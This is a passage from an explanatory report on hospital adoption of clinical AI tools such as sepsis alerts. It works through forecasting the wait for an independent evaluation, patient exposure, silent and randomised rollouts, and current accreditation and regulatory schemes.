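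Imitation is harder to test because neighbouring hospitals may buy a product in the same month for a shared reason, such as a new release from their vendor. A better test would be to study hospitals that adopted a product for a reason unrelated to its quality, such as their record contract coming up for renewal. If their neighbours then adopted it sooner than similar hospitals elsewhere, imitation would be a plausible explanation. To measure staff demand, researchers could survey clinicians before the hospital decides whether to buy.

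A record vendor could provide the best evidence on easy access by offering a new product to its customers in random order. If hospitals offered the product early were much more likely to be using it a year later than hospitals still waiting for any AI offer from the vendor, access would be an important cause of adoption. Comparing outcomes between the two groups during that year would also show whether the product helped or harmed patients before every hospital had it.

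## Forecasting the wait for a new model and deciding whether to proceed

Nobody has collected the data needed to separate the causes of early adoption, but hospitals still have to decide whether to use new models. Suppose a vendor offers a hospital a new sepsis alert in December 2026. A few hospitals have just started using it, and nobody has published an evaluation of it. The hospital can forecast how long the first published evaluation will take, estimate how much the alert will be used before then, and compare the risk of using it now with the downside of waiting.

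### Writing a question with a clear answer

"Will someone test this soon?" is a poor question to forecast, because people could still disagree about the answer years later. A better one is:

By 31 December 2028, will a peer-reviewed journal have published a qualifying test of version 1 of this alert while hospitals are still using that version? To qualify, people independent of the maker must have tested the alert on patients from a hospital that did not supply its development data.

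This question has a 24-month deadline and names the version and the standard of evidence. The forecaster should also write down where she will search for papers and how she will treat doubtful cases, such as an author who once consulted for the vendor. If the vendor replaces version 1 before anyone tests it, the answer is no. Repeating the question for 12 and 36 months gives a rough curve instead of a single number.

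The forecast depends heavily on the standard of evidence required. *Deep learning and generative AI for medical imaging* reports that 19 of the 1,048 studies on real clinical data in Chen and colleagues' review of language models were randomised trials, which is under 2 percent. This share of studies isn't the chance that a given product gets a trial, but a forecaster who would give 50 percent to an external validation should still give a much lower probability to a randomised trial.

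### How the comparison group changes the forecast

The starting probability should come from what happened to similar products. The table applies the 24-month question to four groups with known histories.

| Comparison group | What happened | Implied chance within 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| Formulas for heart disease and stroke risk | 10.5% had an independent validation within five years | At most 10% |
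| Radiology AI newly listed in Europe, 2020 to 2023 | About half had any paper by March 2023 | Probably below 50% |
| Epic's two sepsis models | First validation after 30 to 41 months, then 23 to 32 months | None or one of two |
| Generative AI since 2023 | Almost all had an evaluation within 17 months | Close to 100% |

None of these groups fits a new sepsis alert well. Hospitals may never have used many of the risk formulas. The radiology figure includes papers that vendors helped write. Two versions of one famous model are too small a sample to generalize from. The generative AI record tracks whole kinds of product, so a test of any one scribe counted as the end of the wait for all scribes.

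The hospital would do better to list every alert of this kind that hospitals have deployed since, say, 2019, including those that nobody tested. Suppose the list matches the ten hypothetical products whose waits we calculated earlier. Their cumulative incidence, the share evaluated while still in use, was 30 percent at month 24. If five of the ten were sepsis alerts, including the three evaluated by month 14, the cumulative incidence at month 24 would be 60 percent for sepsis alerts and zero for the others.

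Sepsis alerts are the closest match, but five products are too few to give a reliable figure. A simple compromise is to average their figure with the one for the whole list, which gives 45 percent.

### Adjusting the starting probability

The forecaster can then adjust for differences between the new alert and the comparison products. Researchers need the model's scores alongside patients' outcomes, as well as permission to publish. Suppose this vendor makes scores hard to export and requires customers to get its consent before publishing results. The forecaster judges that evaluations will therefore appear at two-thirds of the usual rate. At the usual rate, 55 percent of such alerts would still lack an evaluation at month 24. At the slower rate, about 0.55^(2/3), or 67 percent, would lack one, so the chance of an evaluation by then falls from 45 to 33 percent.

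The two-thirds figure is a guess, though not an extreme one. Risk formulas published with complete information got their first independent validation at 2.65 times the rate of those published with incomplete information. Applying that full difference here would cut the 45 percent to 20 percent, but better reporting may not have caused all of the difference.

The chance falls further if the vendor replaces versions quickly. Some of the comparison products were themselves replaced before anyone tested them, so the forecaster should adjust only for how much faster this vendor replaces its versions. If it plans a new version every year, perhaps a quarter of the evaluations that would otherwise have come in time will arrive too late. That lowers the chance from 33 percent to 0.33 × 0.75, or about 25 percent.

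| Starting group | Starting probability | After adjusting for access and cooperation | After adjusting for turnover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five sepsis alerts | 60% | 46% | 34% |
| Halfway between the groups | 45% | 33% | 25% |
| All ten products | 30% | 21% | 16% |

The final probability ranges from 16 to 34 percent depending on the comparison group, so the hospital should report that range along with its best estimate. If it picks comparison products because their vendors also restricted publication, it should not then lower the probability for this vendor's restrictions, because that would count the same fact twice.

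### Scoring the forecast

When the deadline passes, the hospital can calculate a Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if an evaluation appeared and 0 if not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 25 percent scores 0.06 if no evaluation appears and 0.56 if one does. A forecast of 50 percent scores 0.25 either way.

One score is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, since an unlikely event may have happened. Suppose a group of hospitals forecasts whether researchers will evaluate each of ten products in time, and researchers evaluate three. A forecaster who gave every product a 30 percent chance would average 0.21, while one who gave 60 percent to five products, including those three, and 10 percent to the rest would average a better 0.125. The second forecaster knew something about which products attract researchers, so the hospitals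 should give her forecasts more weight next time.

### From months to exposure

Exposure before evidence measures how many patients the model will affect before anyone publishes a test, which a forecast in months doesn't show. Its unit is the hospital-month, meaning one hospital using the model for one month.

Suppose use grows evenly to 200 hospitals over 24 months and then holds. The exposure after *t* months is

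*E*(*t*) = 200 × *t*² / 48, for *t* up to 24

*E*(*t*) = 2,400 + 200 × (*t* − 24), for *t* above 24

| Month of the first published evaluation | Hospitals using the model | Hospital-months before evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 50 | 150 |
| 12 | 100 | 600 |
| 24 | 200 | 2,400 |
| 36 | 200 | 4,800 |

Evaluating a model at month 12 instead of month 36 cuts the wait to a third and the exposure before evaluation to an eighth. Few hospitals have the model in the early months, so most of its eventual users would have an early study's results before they start using it. If each hospital scores 1,000 patients a month, the model will have scored patients 600,000 times by month 12 and 4.8 million times by month 36, with some patients scored more than once.

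The advantage disappears when every hospital starts at once, as they may when a record vendor sends an update to all its customers. With 200 hospitals from the first day, an evaluation at month 12 comes after 2,400 hospital-months of exposure and one at month 36 after 7,200, so exposure grows in proportion to the wait. Updates to popular products are therefore a particular problem. If the vendor replaces the alert at month 24, the new version starts with 200 hospitals, and a 12-month wait for its first test produces four times as much exposure as the same wait did for the original.

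A single hospital's exposure also grows at a constant rate from the day it starts using the model. The early study is therefore worth more to the country than to the first adopters, who may have little reason to speed it up.

### The cost of waiting

Exposure to the model is harmful only if the model itself is harmful. If the alert works, each hospital-month of use may save lives, so delay may lead to preventable deaths. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) warns that badly designed rules, whether too strict or too loose, could delay patients' access to useful tools. The Chamber represents device makers, who profit from early sales, but that interest doesn't determine whether the argument is sound.

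Sepsis is a good example because hours matter. Wong and colleagues found that when version 2 of Epic's model correctly flagged a patient, it did so a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours, depending on the health system, before staff first ordered antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test. A hospital that waited for their study went without those warnings for at least 30 months after the first documented use. It is still unknown whether the warnings would have saved anyone there.

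A rough calculation helps to show when waiting is worthwhile:

expected lives saved = *p* × *B* × *T* − *q* × *H* × *D*

Here *p* is the chance that the alert works, and *B* is the number of deaths it prevents each month if it does. *T* is the number of months the hospital would otherwise wait. The chance that the alert does harm is *q*, and *H* is the number of deaths it causes each month if it does. *D* is the number of months until the hospital notices the harm and stops. Otherwise, the alert takes up staff time but has no effect on deaths.

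That last possibility deserves a lot of weight. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* cites reviews in which many AI warning systems did not affect mortality and some may have lengthened intensive care stays.

Suppose the hospital treats 100 patients with sepsis a month, of whom ten die. A good alert would prevent one death every two months. A bad alert would cause one extra death every two months, for example because nurses check on patients less often when it hasn't gone off. The chance that the alert is harmful is 20 percent, and if the hospital doesn't start now, it will wait 24 months. The table gives the expected number of lives saved by starting now.

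| Chance that the alert works | Hospital stops a harmful alert after 3 months | Hospital does not notice the harm for 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | +3.3 | +1.2 |
| 10% | +0.9 | −1.2 |

Starting now beats waiting in three of the four cases. Waiting is better only when the alert is unlikely to work and its harm stays hidden. The inputs are invented, so the exact results don't matter much, but the calculation shows which facts a hospital should try to find out.

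*D* is the hardest to determine. With ten deaths a month, the hospital expects 240 in two years, and chance alone would commonly move that total by 15 in either direction. A harmful alert would add 12, so the hospital could watch its death rate for two years and not see the problem. To notice it within three months, staff would have to monitor something more frequent, such as how many patients with sepsis the alert missed and how long they waited for antibiotics.

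Records of disagreement between staff and software can also reveal problems. Nonalgorithmic describes a Medicare pilot in which AI helps decide whether to approve treatments in advance. In Texas, the AI approved 62 percent of requests, and the approval rate rose to 84 percent after clinicians reviewed them. The clinicians approved more than half of the requests that the AI had not, which we know only because the government kept records.

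When a hospital notices that an AI tool is causing harm, someone must be able to stop it. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) reports a talk by Marcus Schabacker, the head of ECRI, a nonprofit that collects reports of problems with medical devices. He urged hospitals to decide before deployment who has the authority to take a tool offline. He also doubted that having a clinician glance at each result offers much protection unless the hospital checks how often these reviewers catch serious errors.

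*D* also includes the time it takes to remove the software, which is a strong reason to demand more evidence before adopting a record system than before adopting an alert.

### Waiting for evidence that may not come

The forecast matters because waiting is useful only if the hospital learns something. With a 25 percent chance of an evaluation within 24 months, a hospital that waits has a 75 percent chance of facing the same decision in December 2028 with no published test, having given up two years of possible benefit. If a journal had already accepted a large independent study, waiting a few months would be sensible because the hospital would give up little benefit.

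Waiting also works less well when everyone does it. Researchers can test a model's accuracy on stored records without deploying it, but they can't measure how staff respond to an alert that no hospital uses. Some hospital has to go first, and it should set up its early use to produce evidence, ideally for other hospitals as well.

### Running the model silently

A hospital can run the alert on current patients without showing anyone the scores, and later compare the scores with what happened. This takes longer than testing on old records but reveals problems that such testing may miss. According to *High Time for Pathology AI*, running software silently can check its accuracy on incoming cases, technical reliability, speed and compatibility with the hospital's data. It can't directly show whether the software reduces workload.

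*Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes a British study in which software read chest X-rays in the background while hospital radiologists worked as usual. The team used the results to choose the software's settings and to prepare a safety case, a document explaining why a system is safe enough to use. Managers could approve the work as a service evaluation because it did not affect patient care. In the United States, *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* explains that such a study usually qualifies for a faster ethics review, although the review board must formally decide whether the software is a medical device.

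The length of a silent run should depend on the number of cases collected rather than a fixed period. It takes roughly 100 sepsis cases to estimate, to within about 10 percentage points, the share that an alert catches. The hospital in the example would have enough cases in a month, but one with ten cases a month would need about ten months. Small hospitals could finish sooner by pooling their results, if they run the same version.

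*Clinical AI Beyond Development* cites a 2026 review by Tikhomirov and colleagues, which found that researchers describe and report silent trials in many different ways and that no formal guidance exists. Before looking at any scores, a hospital should therefore write down its threshold, its definition of sepsis and the result that would make it reject the alert.

### How alerts distort their own results

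Silent running has to come before the alerts go live, because live alerts change the outcomes that researchers use to judge them. Suppose 100 patients on a group of wards will deteriorate without help. The alert flags 60 of them, along with 200 patients who would have been fine. Staff respond quickly and prevent 30 of the 60 from deteriorating.

| Measure | Alert running silently | Alert live |
|---|---|---|
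| Patients who deteriorate | 100 | 70 |
| Of those, patients the alert flagged | 60 | 30 |
| Sensitivity | 60% | 43% |
| Alerts that appear correct | 60 of 260 (23%) | 30 of 260 (12%) |

The alert has prevented 30 patients from deteriorating, yet it looks less accurate because each of those patients now counts as a false alarm. A hospital that judged it by accuracy alone might switch off an alert that works well.

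With sepsis, a live alert can also distort the results in the other direction, because the cultures and antibiotics it prompts count towards the diagnosis. Since the alert may distort results in both directions, researchers can't correct them by assuming they are always too low or always too high.

Comparing death rates before and after the launch avoids this problem but, as in the COMPOSER study, can't separate the alert's effect from other changes. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* also mentions regression to the mean, in which a better period tends to follow an unusually bad one. A hospital that buys an alert after a terrible winter will probably see improvement in the spring even if the alert has no effect.

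### Randomising the rollout

A randomised rollout, like the one in the Saudi sepsis trial, avoids both problems. The hospital randomly chooses which wards get the alert first and keeps computing hidden scores on the others. It might switch on the alert in a third of its wards every six weeks, much as UW Health staggered its AI scribe. The hidden scores also let the hospital measure accuracy on patients whom no alert has affected.

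Hospitals often train staff and switch on software one ward at a time. When they do, drawing lots for the order adds no delay, which should ease concerns about withholding an alert from patients who could benefit. It also seems fairer than starting with the most enthusiastic ward.

Another objection is that trials are too slow for software. *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* points out that a randomised trial typically takes at least a year, and the model may be outdated by the end. This is a good reason to keep trials short and measure outcomes that change quickly. MetroHealth's trial of Epic's first sepsis model ran for about five months and still found a difference in how soon patients got antibiotics.

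The expense of randomised trials is also a fair concern. *AI as an intervention* recommends silent trials partly for that reason, and it makes sense to use the cheaper test to reject bad models first. *Clinical deployment environments* instead argues for making randomisation part of routine operations, since a model that is useful at one hospital can be useless at another, and no single trial can settle its value permanently. Randomised evaluation was rare at the time. Of about 350,000 studies registered on ClinicalTrials.gov in 2020, 358 evaluated machine learning in health, and 66 of those were randomised.

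One hospital can't expect to measure an effect on deaths. A trial needs about 110,000 patients to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that an alert cuts mortality from 10 to 9.5 percent. The hospital in the example would need 92 years to enrol that many. Two hundred hospitals of that size could enrol them in under six months if they randomised individual patients, although randomising wards would require more patients. The best time for a large trial is therefore the short period when a product is spreading to new hospitals.

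We compare four options for the hospital over the same 24 months. We assume that a three-month silent run exposes half of the harmful alerts, a six-month randomised rollout with half the wards switched on exposes half of the rest, and neither test rejects a good alert. Harmful alerts that pass go unnoticed. The figures are expected lives saved, again with a 20 percent chance of harm at the start.

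| Option | 30% chance that the alert works | 10% chance that the alert works |
|---|---|---|
| Full rollout at once | +1.2 | −1.2 |
| Waiting 24 months | 0 | 0 |
| Silent run, then full rollout | +2.1 | 0 |
| Silent run, randomised rollout, then full rollout | +2.2 | +0.4 |

The silent run accounts for most of the improvement and takes only three months. For the promising alert, the randomised stage adds almost no local benefit, because patients on the waiting wards go without the alert for a while. The randomised stage is more valuable when the hospital has doubts about the alert, and it produces evidence that other hospitals can use if someone publishes it.

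Full rollout without a test can still be the right choice. If an alert were very likely to work, for example because a trial had already shown that a similar one saved lives, even a three-month silent test could do more harm than good. Skipping the test can also be right for a tool whose errors are obvious and harmless. But a hospital should wait if the tool would be hard to remove and can't be tested first.

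### What accreditors and regulators ask for

None of the main schemes in late 2026 requires a hospital to wait for a published evaluation. The best known is a certification for the responsible use of AI, which the Joint Commission, a major accreditor of US hospitals, launched in June (Garewal, 2026, *U.S. Hospitals Race to Adapt as Generative AI Takes Hold*). It covers governance, data management, bias, monitoring and staff training. The scheme is voluntary and does not validate individual products (Fierce Healthcare, *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations*). In August, a New Jersey health system became the first to earn the certification (Hughes, 2026, *Hackensack Meridian Health first to earn Joint Commission’s responsible health AI certification*).

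The certification grew out of *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare*, 2025 guidance from the Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI. The guidance tells hospitals to ask vendors how they tested a tool, how they checked for bias, and whether they will validate it on a sample that resembles the hospital's own patients. After deployment, it tells hospitals to check tools that drive clinical decisions more often than those that help with paperwork, and to report safety problems confidentially to an independent body that can share the lessons. The advice is sensible, but outsiders can't use confidential reports to compare named products, and allowing that comparison was the main advantage of the public crash reports for driverless taxis.

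Two other accreditors have started more recently. URAC gave its first health care AI accreditations to three companies in August (Pennic, 2026, *URAC Awards First Health Care Artificial Intelligence Accreditations*). In December, the American College of Radiology (ACR) announced a program that will assess how radiology facilities govern, deploy and monitor AI (Jeffries, 2026, *ACR launches world’s 1st AI accreditation program for radiology facilities*). It begins with ten pilot sites in 2027. ACR also has a registry, Assess-AI, that helps practices monitor their AI's performance. Such a registry could shorten the gap if independent researchers could use it to publish results for named products.

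Federal policy is still unsettled. *FDA seeks feedback on generative AI regulations* (Reuter, 2026) reports that the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI devices in August. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce describes the FDA's approach as judging risk by how independently a device acts and how serious a wrong output would be. That resembles the calculation above, though a hospital should also ask how soon anyone would notice the error. ECRI has an FDA contract to help develop a way to measure how AI devices perform in actual use and is looking for hospitals to take part, but Schabacker gave no timetable.

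People also disagree about who should do the testing. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that groups representing hospitals and doctors want the FDA to hold developers responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI devices, because developers are best placed to evaluate them. Developers know their products best, but their tests are not independent and can't show how a product performs on a particular hospital's wards. According to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*, former FDA commissioner Scott Gottlieb has proposed a separate framework for models that academic hospitals build and use themselves. He argues that these models should be regulated, but not under the rules for commercial devices.

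For now, the purchase contract is the hospital's most useful tool. It can require the disclosures that federal rules will soon stop requiring, which Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to request again with every model update. A hospital could also ask for the right to export scores, run the model silently before paying in full, get notice of each new version and publish its results without the vendor's consent. In the worked forecast, the vendor's restrictions cut the chance of a timely evaluation from 45 to 33 percent, so a hospital that negotiates them away also helps other customers.
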